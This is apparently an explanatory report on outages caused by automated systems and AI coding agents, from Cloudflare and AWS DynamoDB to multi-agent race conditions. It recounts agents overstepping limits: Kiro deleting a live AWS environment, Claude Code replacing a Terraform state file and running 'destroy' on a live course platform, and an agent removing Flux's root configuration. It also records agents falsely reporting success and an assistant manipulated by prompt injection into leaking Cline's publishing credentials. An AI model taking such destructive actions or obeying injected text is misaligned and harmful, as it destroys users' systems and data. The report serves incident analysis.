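Recovery took much longer. Most affected customers had lost only the announcement of their addresses and could restore it themselves from Cloudflare's dashboard. About 300 prefixes had also lost the settings that linked them to Cloudflare's products, and engineers had to send a new configuration to every machine at the edge of the network to restore them. Tuber and Trumic put the incident at 6 hours and 7 minutes, though the start and end times in their log, 17:56 and 23:03, are 5 hours and 7 minutes apart.

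Deleting prefixes by hand was risky, but an operator dealing with one customer's request would have been unlikely to remove a thousand prefixes that belonged to others. Cloudflare automated the work before it had finished the controls that would have limited the damage from a mistake. Hochstein considers some of this unavoidable, because a known risk remains until the repair is ready. He also says that clean-up is always dangerous, since nobody can be entirely sure that something is unused, but that leaving things in place is risky too. Rogers's deleted filter is an example of the danger of clean-up, and Knight's leftover code shows the risk of leaving things in place.

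### The repairs announced in May 2026

On May 1, 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had finished the work that would have prevented the November and December outages. In most cases, its own configuration changes no longer reach the whole network at once. A new tool called Snapstone packages a change and releases it gradually, with health checks and automatic rollback. The package can contain a data file, like the one in November, or a switch, like the one in December. Before Snapstone, teams could release configuration changes gradually, but each had to do much of the work itself, and Cloudflare did not apply the method consistently.

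Cloudflare has also begun to divide services into separate copies for different groups of customers. Each update to the service that runs customers' own programs goes first to the copy for free customers. The service was updated this way more than 50 times in one week, so changes can be frequent even when they are rolled out in stages.

If a machine cannot read a new configuration, it now keeps the last good one where possible, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If no usable old version exists, each service either lets traffic through with reduced functions or stops it, as its team decided in advance. Under these rules, the bot software would reject November's oversized file and continue with the previous one. The websites would stay up, though the old file might miss some new bots. If there were no usable old file, the software would let visitors through.

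This protection works only if the software can detect that a configuration is bad. A fraud rule with its threshold set to 940 instead of 900 is still readable, so the software would load it. February's deletion requests were also valid commands.

For that kind of fault, Tuber and Trumic proposed a circuit breaker, an automatic control that halts changes when they are too fast or too broad. It would respond to the rapid withdrawal of many prefixes, even if each withdrawal looked legitimate. Signs that customers' services had stopped working could also trigger it. The control does not depend on knowing whether a particular deletion is right, so it could restrain an agent as well as a faulty script. The threshold is hard to choose because a large customer may have good reason to remove hundreds of prefixes in a day. Cloudflare's May announcement mentions neither the February outage nor the circuit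 breaker, so it is unclear whether the company has built one.

Cloudflare also changed how its staff get access in an emergency. In both 2025 outages, its security systems had kept engineers from tools they needed, and some internal systems had failed along with the network, as at Rogers. Only a handful of people could use the emergency access routes, which covered few tools. Cloudflare added backup ways to authorise staff for 18 important services, and more than 200 people practised the emergency procedures on April 7.

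*Widespread outage hits X, Reddit, Teams, Cloudflare and other services* (Combs, 2026) reports that Cloudflare was investigating a cut fibre-optic cable when X, Reddit and other services had trouble on June 22. Staging configuration changes would not prevent a cut cable, so later disruptions are not necessarily evidence of whether these repairs work.

### AI reviewers and written rules

Another repair uses AI agents to review code. Cloudflare collected its engineering rules in the Codex and made them mandatory for all engineering and product teams. One rule bans the programming shortcut that turned November's error into a crash, except in tests and build scripts. Another requires a service to check that the systems it depends on are in an expected state. Cloudflare says reviewers would have rejected the code behind the November and December outages if it had enforced these rules earlier.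 This claim is plausible, but it is weak evidence that the rules will catch an unfamiliar fault, because engineers wrote them after they knew what had failed.

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system in which up to seven AI reviewers examine each change an engineer proposes, each looking for a different kind of problem, such as security, performance or compliance with the Codex. A coordinating agent removes duplicates and doubtful findings, then approves or blocks the change. The system favours approval, and a single warning in an otherwise clean change does not block it. An engineer can override the AI by commenting "break glass". In the first 30 days of measured use, engineers did this 288 times across 48,095 proposed changes. The low number suggests that the reviewers rarely obstructed engineers, but it does not show how many dangerous changes the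 reviewers missed.

The amount of scrutiny depends mainly on the size of the change. A change of ten lines or fewer, in no more than 20 files, gets one general reviewer and a less capable coordinator, unless its files appear to concern security. This keeps the average cost of a small review to 20 cents, compared with $1.68 for a full one. But size is a poor guide to what a change can break, and the edit to the fraud threshold would probably qualify for the lightest review.

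Cloudflare acknowledges that its AI reviewers regularly struggle with effects across systems. They can flag a change to how programs communicate, but they cannot confirm that every affected program has been updated to match. November's outage began when a change to database permissions altered the result of a query in a different system. In February, the clean-up task and the server interpreted an empty value differently.

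Reimann reports in *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* that the AI reviewer flagged close to 230,000 departures from the Codex over about four months in 2026 and withheld approval over almost 16,000 of them. A newly approved rule is advisory and can block a change only after Cloudflare separately decides to enforce it. The figures do not show how many of the objections were correct or whether any prevented an outage.

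As Cloudflare's engineers adopted AI tools, proposed code changes rose from about 5,600 a week to more than 8,700, which helps explain why the company relies on AI to review them. People can change the AI reviewers' settings. In April 2026, Cloudflare could switch off an AI supplier for all the reviewers with one central setting, and running reviews would move to other models within five seconds. That is useful when a supplier has an outage, but a mistaken edit to the same settings could weaken reviews across more than 5,000 code repositories.

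## Two automated systems overwriting each other: Amazon Web Services, October 2025

An Amazon database service failed in October 2025 because two copies of the same program changed the same record in an unlucky order, although each copy followed its rules. Cloudflare's outages, the first of which came a month later, each began with a single faulty change.

DynamoDB is an AWS service that stores data for many companies and for much of AWS itself. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, 2025, it became unreachable in Northern Virginia, one of the regions into which AWS groups its data centres. Customers could connect again in under three hours, but other services in the region kept failing until the next afternoon.

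### The planner and the enactors

Computers connect to each other by numeric addresses, but people and programs use names. A DNS record links a name to an address, so a program connecting to DynamoDB first looks up the database's name and receives an address. If the record is empty, the program has no address to connect to, even when the database is running normally.

DynamoDB's DNS names point to hundreds of load balancers, machines that spread requests across servers. Amazon keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for the service and changes them constantly as it adds capacity or avoids faulty equipment. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two components that make these changes without human approval. A planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a plan listing which ones should receive traffic and what share each should get. An enactor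 then applies the latest plan to the records. Each plan covers all of DynamoDB's endpoints, the names customers use to reach it.

Amazon runs three enactors in separate locations so that the work continues if one fails. They all do the same job and do not communicate with each other. In a talk transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard explained that a lock kept the enactors from updating the same endpoint at once. A lock gives one program the sole right to make a change until the program releases the lock or it expires. Each endpoint had its own lock. Amazon had considered locks that covered several endpoints but decided against the extra complexity, so no lock covered the whole process of applying a plan.

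### How an old plan replaced a new one

Before applying a plan, an enactor checked once that it was newer than the plan last applied. It then worked through the endpoints, waiting and retrying whenever another enactor held a lock. This was usually quick, so the result of the check was still true at the end. On October 19 it was not. (The plan numbers below are illustrative.)

1. Enactor A checks that plan 110 is newer than the plan in force and starts applying it.
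2. A repeatedly fails to get a lock and falls behind. The planner keeps writing newer plans.
3. Enactor B applies plan 145 to every endpoint, then starts a clean-up that deletes very old plans.
4. A finally gets the lock for DynamoDB's main endpoint and replaces plan 145 with plan 110. It does not repeat the check from step 1.
5. B's clean-up deletes plan 110 because of its age. The main endpoint's record is now empty.
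6. The enactors try to install newer plans, but every attempt fails.

Plan 110 was good when the planner wrote it. Amazon had designed the system to tolerate an older plan briefly replacing a newer one, but not a plan this old. Deleting an old plan is harmless if no record depends on it. The outage happened only because Plan 110 replaced a newer plan and was then deleted soon afterward.

The last step prolonged the failure. Whenever an enactor installed a plan, it also updated a second record that let staff roll back to the previous plan. This time the previous plan no longer existed, and the code could not handle its absence. Amazon had combined the two updates in one transaction, in which either both succeed or neither does, so the failed rollback update blocked the new plan too. Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that all five mechanisms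 involved were there to improve reliability: the spare enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the transaction and the rollback record.

Howard said that a test could run a million times without producing this sequence. After the outage, Amazon built a formal model, a mathematical description of the states the system can reach, and found that the original design did not contain the fault. Small later departures from the design had introduced it. A reviewer would therefore have been right to approve the design, and a model built at that time would have helped only if someone had kept comparing it with the code. Amazon later made this comparison with its AI assistant, Amazon Q, which found the critical differences along with others that were only simplifications in the model.

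### Why recovery took until the afternoon

The responsible team alone received hundreds of alarms. One pointed directly to the cause, but staff took 15 minutes to find it among the rest. At 12:38 a.m., they identified the DNS records as the source of the outage. Many of their repair tools relied on the enactors, which had just failed, so they fixed some of the tools first. They restored the record at 2:25 a.m., and customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes as their computers discarded stored copies of the empty answer.

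By then the failure had spread to EC2, which rents out virtual servers. EC2's control software holds a lease on every physical server, a temporary claim that it renews by checking the server every few minutes. The checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases expired during the outage. Virtual servers that were already running kept running, as Amazon intends by separating its control and data planes, but EC2 could not start new ones on a physical server without a lease.

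When DynamoDB recovered, the control software had so many leases to renew that its attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Amazon had no established procedure for this. Engineers tried several remedies, then began limiting incoming work and restarting selected machines at 4:14 a.m. The software had renewed all the leases by 5:28 a.m.

Another system, which sends network settings to new virtual servers, then developed a backlog, and some servers started without a working connection. The system that checks the health of load balancers put these servers into use before their connections worked. Its results alternated between failing and healthy, so it kept removing working equipment from DNS and putting it back. The extra work slowed the checks and triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service. Engineers disabled automatic failover at 9:36 a.m., and AWS says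 this ended the connection errors.

The disruption ended at 2:20 p.m., about 14 and a half hours after it began, although some customers' data warehouses stayed unavailable until early on October 21. The DNS record was empty for only the first 2 hours and 37 minutes. The disruption continued because other systems had lost their state or built up a queue, and correcting the record could not fix either problem.

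### What Amazon switched off and changed

Amazon turned off the planner and the enactors in every region, since the same race could have happened in any of them. It left the existing records in place, and could do so for a while because it installs DynamoDB's capacity weeks or months before that capacity is needed. Engineers had fixed and validated the code by October 22, and the automation was running again worldwide by October 28. Neither AWS nor Howard describes the corrected code.

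AWS also promised extra protection against incorrect DNS plans, tests of how EC2 recovers its leases, and a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. The limit resembles the circuit breaker that Cloudflare's engineers proposed four months later.

Howard said Amazon was already dividing DynamoDB into separate copies, each with its own DNS management, so that one bad update could not affect a whole region. Amazon also considered sending routine updates through a slower route that might take hours. Most plans dealt with routine changes in capacity or traffic, and Howard believed that with fewer plans the fault would never have surfaced. But if routine updates took the slower route, engineers would rarely use the fast one and might find in an emergency that it no longer worked.

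### Google's maintenance software in June 2019

Google had an outage in 2019 in which one automated system shut down another. When a data centre needs work on its power supply, for example, Google's maintenance software moves or stops the programs running there. Google Cloud (2019) found that two settings and a bug together caused the outage. The programs that controlled the network were set to be stopped during maintenance, and the systems managing them were marked as eligible for a rare type of maintenance. Google considered both settings normally harmless. The bug allowed the software to stop programs in several physical locations at once.

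A maintenance event meant for one location began at 11:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 2 and stopped network control programs in several locations. As designed, the network kept working on its last instructions for a few minutes. Then routes between the affected locations disappeared, and the regions stopped using more than half of their network capacity (Treynor Sloss, 2019, *An update on Sunday’s service disruption*). Google Cloud Storage lost 30% of its traffic, and about 1% of active Gmail users, or millions of people, had trouble with their accounts.

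The congestion also slowed the tools engineers needed for the repair. The engineers found the cause and halted the maintenance software at 1:01 p.m., but the stopped programs had lost their configuration, which staff had to rebuild and distribute. Full service returned at 4:10 p.m.

Google's failure came from a single program stopping more than it should have, not from a race between two. Like Amazon, Google had spare copies of its control software, which protected it against the failure of any one copy but did not help when this program stopped them all. Google Cloud said it would make its cluster managers reject requests to stop programs in several locations at once, whatever their source. A check in the system that receives a change also covers senders that nobody had thought of, which could include an AI agent.

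### When several AI agents write to one system

Amazon's enactors were identical programs with the same goal. AI agents that share a system may have different tasks, and they take much longer to act on what they read. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many apparent failures of communication between agents are really this old timing problem. A program typically carries out a command in milliseconds, while a language model may reason for seconds or minutes before issuing it.

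A rough calculation shows the difference. Suppose that other agents change a setting at random moments, once every ten minutes on average. The chance that it changes between one agent's reading it and acting on it is

**chance = 1 − e^(−t/10)**

where t is the gap in minutes. A script that acts after 5 milliseconds would use an outdated value about once in 120,000 attempts. An agent that reasons for three minutes would do so 26% of the time.

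In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) produced such a failure on a live cluster managed by Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines. A faulty update had left three services running the wrong image (the packaged copy of a program). One agent had to find and repair every affected service. A second had to prepare a trial copy of one of them, called a canary, which would later receive a little live traffic.

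The first agent listed the services before the canary existed. The second agent read the service's image before the first had repaired it, and copied the bad image into the canary. Both agents reported success. The canary was not yet running, so nothing would have gone wrong until it received customer traffic. If either agent had finished before the other started, the canary would have had the correct image.

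The two agents never wrote to the same object, so a rule giving each its own part of the system would not have prevented this. A reviewer who looked at only one agent's changes would have found a completed task. The first agent's final check detected the canary, but the agent treated it as outside its assignment.

### Locks, version checks and single writers

A lock would have made the second agent wait for the repair, but an agent must hold its lock until its work is finished. The software company Cursor tried locks with many coding agents on one project. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held locks too long or failed to release them, and that 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three. Agents sometimes changed the shared file without taking the lock.

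Locks that expire prevent a crashed program from blocking other programs indefinitely. But as *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) explains, a program that pauses for longer than its lock lasts may resume and write even though another program now holds the lock.

A version check at the moment of writing deals with this. Each write includes the version it was based on, and the system rejects the write if that version is no longer current. Programmers also use numbered permissions called fencing tokens, which let the storage itself validate each request, as the documentation for the data store etcd explains. Amazon's enactors checked the version too early. A check at the moment of writing that allowed only plans newer than the one in force would have blocked plan 110. Staff would still need a way to restore an old plan deliberately, for example by giving its contents a new number.

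For the canary, the system would have to check everything the second agent had read, including the image it copied. Checking only the canary's own version would reveal nothing, because nobody else had written to it. *S-Bus* (2026), which tracks what agents read, records no corruption in 884,110 writes. But Lyu and colleagues point out that its tracking missed 74% of the reads in one set of coding tasks.

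Rejected work is also expensive when an agent has spent minutes on it. Lyu and colleagues tested several methods on ten pairs of tasks. Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly, though this is no estimate of ordinary failure rates because they had chosen the pairs to conflict. Locks saved almost no time over running the agents one after the other. Version checks with a full restart were slower than that and used 1.83 times as much model output and input. The canary case shows the trade-off:

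| Method | Time in seconds | Canary's final image |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 | Correct |
| No coordination | 31.8 | Bad |
| Locks | 53.1 | Correct |
| Version check and restart | 63.7 | Correct |
| Notify the agent, which repairs its work | 32.8 | Correct |

Lyu and colleagues propose the last method, which tells an agent when something it read has changed and lets the agent decide what to redo. It was nearly as fast as no coordination, but in 5% of runs across the ten pairs, the agent misjudged whether the change mattered. That error rate may be acceptable for a calendar but too high for a bank's payment rules, where a 20-second wait does little harm.

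Letting only one program write to the system avoids most of these conflicts. Other agents can read the system and propose changes, which that program applies in order. STRATUS, a repair agent, similarly lets only one of its component agents change the system at a time. The single writer must still check that each proposal is based on current information, or it will apply outdated ones. It can also become a bottleneck, as Lin found when Cursor added an agent to combine the others' work and resolve conflicts.

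Amazon had three enactors because a single writer can fail. Many systems handle this risk by electing a replacement when the current writer stops responding. But the old writer may only have paused, and if it resumes, there are two writers. In *Leader Election*, Medworth (2025), an engineer at Google, uses a serious outage of a Google service to show why such systems also need fencing, which blocks writes from a writer that has been replaced. For important settings, the safest arrangement is therefore one writer at a time, with the system itself checking the version on every write.

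## Two coding agents that deleted live systems: Amazon's Kiro and a Terraform run

The programs that emptied Amazon's DNS record in October 2025 followed fixed rules, but two months later another Amazon service went down after an AI agent, Kiro, chose to delete a live system. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code deleted the live website of an online course provider. Each agent was using an engineer's permissions.

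### Kiro and the cost-tracking service

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending, failed in part of mainland China. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (2026), citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and traced it to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. Engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", the servers and settings the service ran on.

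Engineers often delete and rebuild a test environment because it usually holds nothing anyone needs to keep, and rebuilding can be quicker than finding the fault. In a live environment, customers have no service until the rebuild is finished. Neither Amazon nor the newspaper has explained what Kiro was meant to fix or why recovery took so long. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud, says Kiro tore down and replaced the environment through CloudFormation, Amazon's tool for building infrastructure from text files, but Amazon has not confirmed this.

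A change like this at AWS normally needs a second person's approval, which security standards call dual authorisation. According to the Financial Times, the engineers in this case did not need it. Employees also told the newspaper that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. Kiro could therefore delete a live environment without a second person's approval, because the engineer using it could.

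The employees also described an earlier disruption involving another Amazon assistant, Q Developer. A senior employee said that in both cases engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

### Whether it was user error

In *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI* (2026), Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". The engineer's role (AWS's term for a set of permissions) allowed more than it should have. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. It also stressed that the event affected only one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries.

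Amazon told the newspaper that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if the incident affected an internal system that Amazon does not count as part of AWS.

Amazon has not disputed that Kiro carried out the December change or that nobody else had to approve it. The disagreement is mostly about how to describe the cause. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, and that tighter permissions would have prevented the outage either way. But the permissions only made the deletion possible. Kiro also had to choose it, so the agent's part in the outage was more than a coincidence. A person who knew that customers were using the service might have tried a smaller repair first.

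Neither account is easy to check, because the newspaper's sources are anonymous and Amazon, which sells Kiro, has not published its internal report on the outage. Amazon's remark about the default setting also leaves it unclear whether the engineer approved a request from Kiro, which would be a failure of review, or someone had turned such requests off, so that no review took place.

Afterwards, Amazon required peer review for access to live systems. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* (2026) argues that this fits poorly with blaming the user. But the rule makes sense whether the user or the agent was at fault, because a second reviewer can catch mistaken deletions by either.

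Amazon's retail website then had four serious incidents in one week in early March 2026. One of them kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the phrase had disappeared before the meeting to discuss it. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. If that account is right, the tool did not need write access to contribute to an outage, because a person made the change.

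*Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* (2026), also from the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing such a requirement. The only new approval rule it has confirmed is the peer review that followed the December outage.

### Permissions inherited from an engineer

Companies can give engineers broad permissions partly because engineers use them sparingly. An engineer who can delete a hundred databases usually knows which ones matter and asks a colleague when unsure. AWS notes in its own security guidance that the safety of developers' credentials often depends on human judgment, and that an agent that inherits them acts without that judgment and at machine speed. That guidance is hard to reconcile with Amazon's argument that Kiro's part in the outage was incidental.

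As a remedy, AWS recommends giving each type of agent its own role, so that the agent never inherits its user's credentials. AWS rates how well companies manage agents' permissions, and sharing roles between agents and people belongs to the lowest level of its scale. When they share a role, the log shows only the engineer's role, and an investigator can't tell whether the engineer or the agent made a change. AWS has added labels to some requests so that a company can apply different rules to an agent and the developer it works for. For example, the company could allow an engineer to delete a database but block an agent acting for that engineer from doing so. AWS previewed identities for individual agents at the start of December 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*.

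For some jobs, restricting an agent's write access has little downside. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that Kiro's developers use to investigate alarms. Reading information accounts for 96.9% of its tool calls, so the team can put controls on the rest without slowing most of the work. The agent writes a diagnosis and recommends an action, and the engineer on duty decides. An agent that carries out repairs would need to write far more often.

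Amazon also previewed a service called Greenlight on December 1, 2026. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that customers set rules for their agents, and the service uses mathematical proof to verify that the agents cannot break them. A rule against deleting live environments would have stopped Kiro if somebody had written it and correctly marked which environments were live. Amazon attributes the December outage to limits that somebody had set wrongly, and a proof cannot correct a mistake in the rule itself.

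### How infrastructure-as-code tools work

Infrastructure as code means describing servers, networks and permissions in text files that a tool then makes real. An engineer who wants three servers writes that in a file, and the tool creates or deletes servers until there are three. The description in the files is the desired state. Terraform, a widely used tool of this kind, works as follows:

1. An engineer edits the files that describe the desired state.
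2. Terraform reads its state file, a record of everything it manages. Each entry links a name in the text, such as "course database", to the identifier of a real database in the cloud.
3. The "plan" command looks up the current condition of each recorded item, compares it with the desired state, and lists what Terraform would create, change or delete.
4. The "apply" command carries out that list, normally after a person types "yes", and updates the state file.

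Another command, "destroy", deletes everything that the state file records.

Drift occurs when the real system stops matching the files, usually because someone has changed it by hand. If an engineer moves a website to a larger server but does not edit the files, the next plan will include a change back to the smaller server, and anyone who applies the plan without reading it will undo the move. Terraform checks for drift only in items recorded in its state file, so it may build a second copy of a running system that is missing from that file.

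A Terraform command can therefore have very different effects depending on a file that the command does not mention.

### The missing state file at DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data engineering. Its course platform held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and rankings. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (Grigorev, 2026) describes how Claude Code deleted the platform on the night of February 26.

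He was moving a second website to AWS. Claude Code advised him to keep it separate from the course platform, but he put both in one Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one.

Claude Code ran "plan" and then "apply". Terraform had no state file, so it had no record of the live platform and began to build everything from scratch. Grigorev noticed the long list of new items and stopped the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. He told the agent to use Amazon's command-line tool to identify the duplicates and delete only those.

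Meanwhile, Grigorev copied his Terraform folder from the old computer, including the old state file, and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which Grigorev did not notice. It then reported that it could not finish the clean-up as planned and would run "destroy" instead. It said that because Terraform had created the duplicates, removing them through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev found this logical and let it continue.

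The reasoning was sound for the state file that had been in use a few minutes earlier:

| State file in use | What it records | Effect of "apply" | Effect of "destroy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, on the new computer | Nothing | Builds a second copy of the platform | Deletes nothing |
| New, from the interrupted run | The duplicates | Builds the rest of the second copy | Deletes the duplicates |
| Old, from the previous computer | The live platform | Updates the live platform to match the files | Deletes the live platform |

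Running "destroy" was a first-order action because it deleted the platform directly. Replacing the state file was a second-order change because it deleted nothing in the cloud but altered what every later Terraform command would do. A reviewer watching for dangerous commands could easily have dismissed it as copying a file.

Terraform normally lists what it is about to delete and waits for confirmation. In his timeline, Grigorev attributes the loss to a command run with "auto-approve", an option that skips the confirmation. A list that included the course database would have given him another chance to notice the mistake.

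Grigorev mentions in an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he teaches Terraform, so inexperience does not explain the accident. He blames himself, and Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, notes that Claude Code can be set to ask before taking certain actions. Grigorev now thinks limiting what an agent can reach matters more than trying to block every dangerous command. That night's events support him, because the agent had two ways to delete things and switched to the second when the first failed.

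### How the data came back

The deletion removed the database, the network and the servers. It also removed the automatic backups, which Grigorev had expected to survive. A log showed that AWS had made a backup at 2 a.m. the previous night, but he could not open it. AWS's support staff said the request had been to delete everything.

Grigorev paid for faster support, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. AWS staff found a copy of the database that he could not see from his account, and they used it to restore the database 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows. He does not explain why AWS still had this copy, so other customers can't count on one.

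While he waited, he rebuilt other parts of the system fairly quickly from his Terraform files. Those files describe a database server but do not contain its data, so infrastructure as code can speed up a recovery considerably but does not replace backups.

Grigorev has since moved the state file to shared storage and made backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night, an automatic process restores a copy of the database and runs a query to check that it works. He also turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. He acknowledges that a command can still turn this protection off. An agent with enough permissions could therefore run that command. Grigorev no longer lets Claude Code run Terraform commands or write files in this setup, and he reads each plan and runs it himself.

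### A small deletion that took down a cluster

On June 29, 2026, another coding agent brought down most of a company's live services by deleting a few lines of text. The engineer working with the agent explains what happened in *How I took down prod* (2026).

The company ran its services on a Kubernetes cluster and kept files describing the cluster's desired state in Git, which stores every version of them. A program called Flux read those files every few minutes and changed the cluster to match, without anyone having to run a command like Terraform's "apply". The company had configured Flux to delete anything in the cluster that the files no longer described.

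While investigating why a service would not start, the agent found two blocks of text with the same name and purpose in different files. It assumed one was a duplicate, said it would remove it, and submitted the change before the engineer could press Escape. The same submission also added an unrelated timeout.

The removed block was part of the root configuration, which Flux used to manage everything else in the cluster, including Flux itself. Flux carried out the deletion as instructed, and the engineer could then see only one of about a dozen services. The post describes the others as deleted in one place and frozen in another, so some of the programs may have kept running with nothing managing them.

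A second submission restored the text four minutes after the first, but the cluster did not come back because Flux was no longer there to read it. The engineer applied the restored configuration by hand. Recovery took about 11 minutes after the engineer noticed the problem. Git held the correct earlier version, and the post reports no lost data.

The agent deleted only text, and Flux then carried out the deletion on the live system. A reviewer would have seen a short diff that removed an apparent duplicate, which looks as harmless as Rogers's deletion of a filter during a clean-up. The engineer had once made the same mistake without an agent.

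### How often agents cause outages

Individual cases cannot show how common such failures are. Most of the available figures come from surveys about AI-written code in general, with no separate results for agents with write access.

In October 2026, Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, published one such survey, in which 81% of engineering leaders said their organisation had experienced an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*). Undo surveyed 300 senior leaders in July and August at large American and British companies that develop critical software on complex codebases. These companies probably have more trouble than most, and Undo benefits if readers conclude that AI-written code needs more debugging.

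The 81% is a share of companies, so it does not give the chance that any one change will fail. If each change has an independent chance p of causing an incident, then a company that makes n changes will have at least one incident with probability

**chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n**

A company that made 5,000 AI-assisted changes in six months would have an 81% chance of at least one bad change if about one in 3,000 were bad. For a company that made 100 changes, the rate would have to be about one in 60. The survey's result is consistent with either rate, and a similar survey of human-written code might also produce a high figure.

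Other surveys have similar results and similar weaknesses. In Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* (2026), one in four of the 500 American engineers and engineering leaders surveyed said that AI-generated code had directly caused a complete system outage. In a survey by the monitoring company New Relic, covered by IT Brief UK, 82% reported a failure in a live system linked to AI-generated code within six months. Qodo and New Relic also sell software that helps companies find or prevent such faults.

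The Undo survey is more informative about how faults reach live systems. The leaders surveyed estimated that 35% of AI-generated code went live before their teams fully understood it. 93% also said an AI tool's false statement had led to a wrong diagnosis of a problem, which matters if companies also use agents for repairs.

A fair test would compare changes by agents with changes by people on similar systems. Nolan cites a partial comparison by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Across 470 proposed changes to open-source software, those written by AI had about 1.7 times as many issues as those written by people. But CodeRabbit counted issues in the code, many of which would never cause an outage. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more frequent with AI tools, but gave no figures.

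Even if agents were as reliable as people, they could cause more outages by making more changes. At Cloudflare, proposed code changes rose by about 55% as engineers adopted AI tools. If the share of changes that cause an outage stayed the same, outages would also rise by about 55%.

### The outages of November 2026

A series of outages in November 2026 led many people to suspect AI. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, collected the explanations:

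| Date | Organisation | What happened | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft | Email and other workplace tools failed worldwide | A hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft had begun installing over the summer |
| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights could not take off anywhere in the US for over four hours | A malfunction in the agency's network |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Customers' transactions were delayed | A software bug |
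| November 17 | Apple | The App Store and other services failed | An internal update |
| November 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified information went offline | A fault during scheduled maintenance |

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that an attack had caused them. Microsoft ruled out AI and agents as the cause of its outage.

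The best-supported link to AI is indirect. AI tools had found serious flaws in widely used software, including PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and organisations were rushing to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after being patched for the PHP flaws, and that this was what had happened at the NSA.

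The evidence about the banks is weaker. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, quotes a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner who linked both the banking outages and the NSA's to badly installed patches. JPMorgan Chase mentioned only a software bug, which may or may not have come from a faulty patch.

Goldstein (2026) reports in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* that Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in November alone. According to Forlini, Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to work with 3,000 of its own staff on patching flaws that an Anthropic model had exposed.

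Goldstein, who used to run technology for the city of Chicago, recalls letting patches "bake in", which meant waiting to see whether a fix broke anything at other organisations. This worked like a staged rollout across many companies. Attackers were exploiting the PHP flaws within days, so waiting had become dangerous. But if every organisation installs a patch at once, none can learn from the others' failures.

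In these cases AI increased the number of urgent changes, but people were still responsible for installing them. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff do not always have time to test every update fully. He hopes the number of updates will peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying faults in their software.

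## Agents that install or rewrite other agents: Cline and OpenClaw, 2026

On February 17, 2026, an update to Cline, an AI coding agent, installed a second agent called OpenClaw on users' computers without their consent. An outsider had gained access to Cline's release process by manipulating an AI assistant connected to it. OpenClaw agents can also rewrite the instructions they will follow the next day, without any outsider's help.

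### The update that installed a second agent

Developers install the command-line version of Cline from npm, a public registry of software packages. The maintainers had connected an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude to the project's GitHub page, where it read and answered users' problem reports. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, so strangers wrote much of what the assistant read. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is given to read as one stream of text, and it sometimes follows instructions that a stranger has put in that material.

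According to The Hacker News (2026), Cline's maintainers had given the assistant far more access than it needed. Security researcher Adnan Khan found that an outsider who steered the assistant could obtain the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. Someone then did so, and it is not clear who or why.

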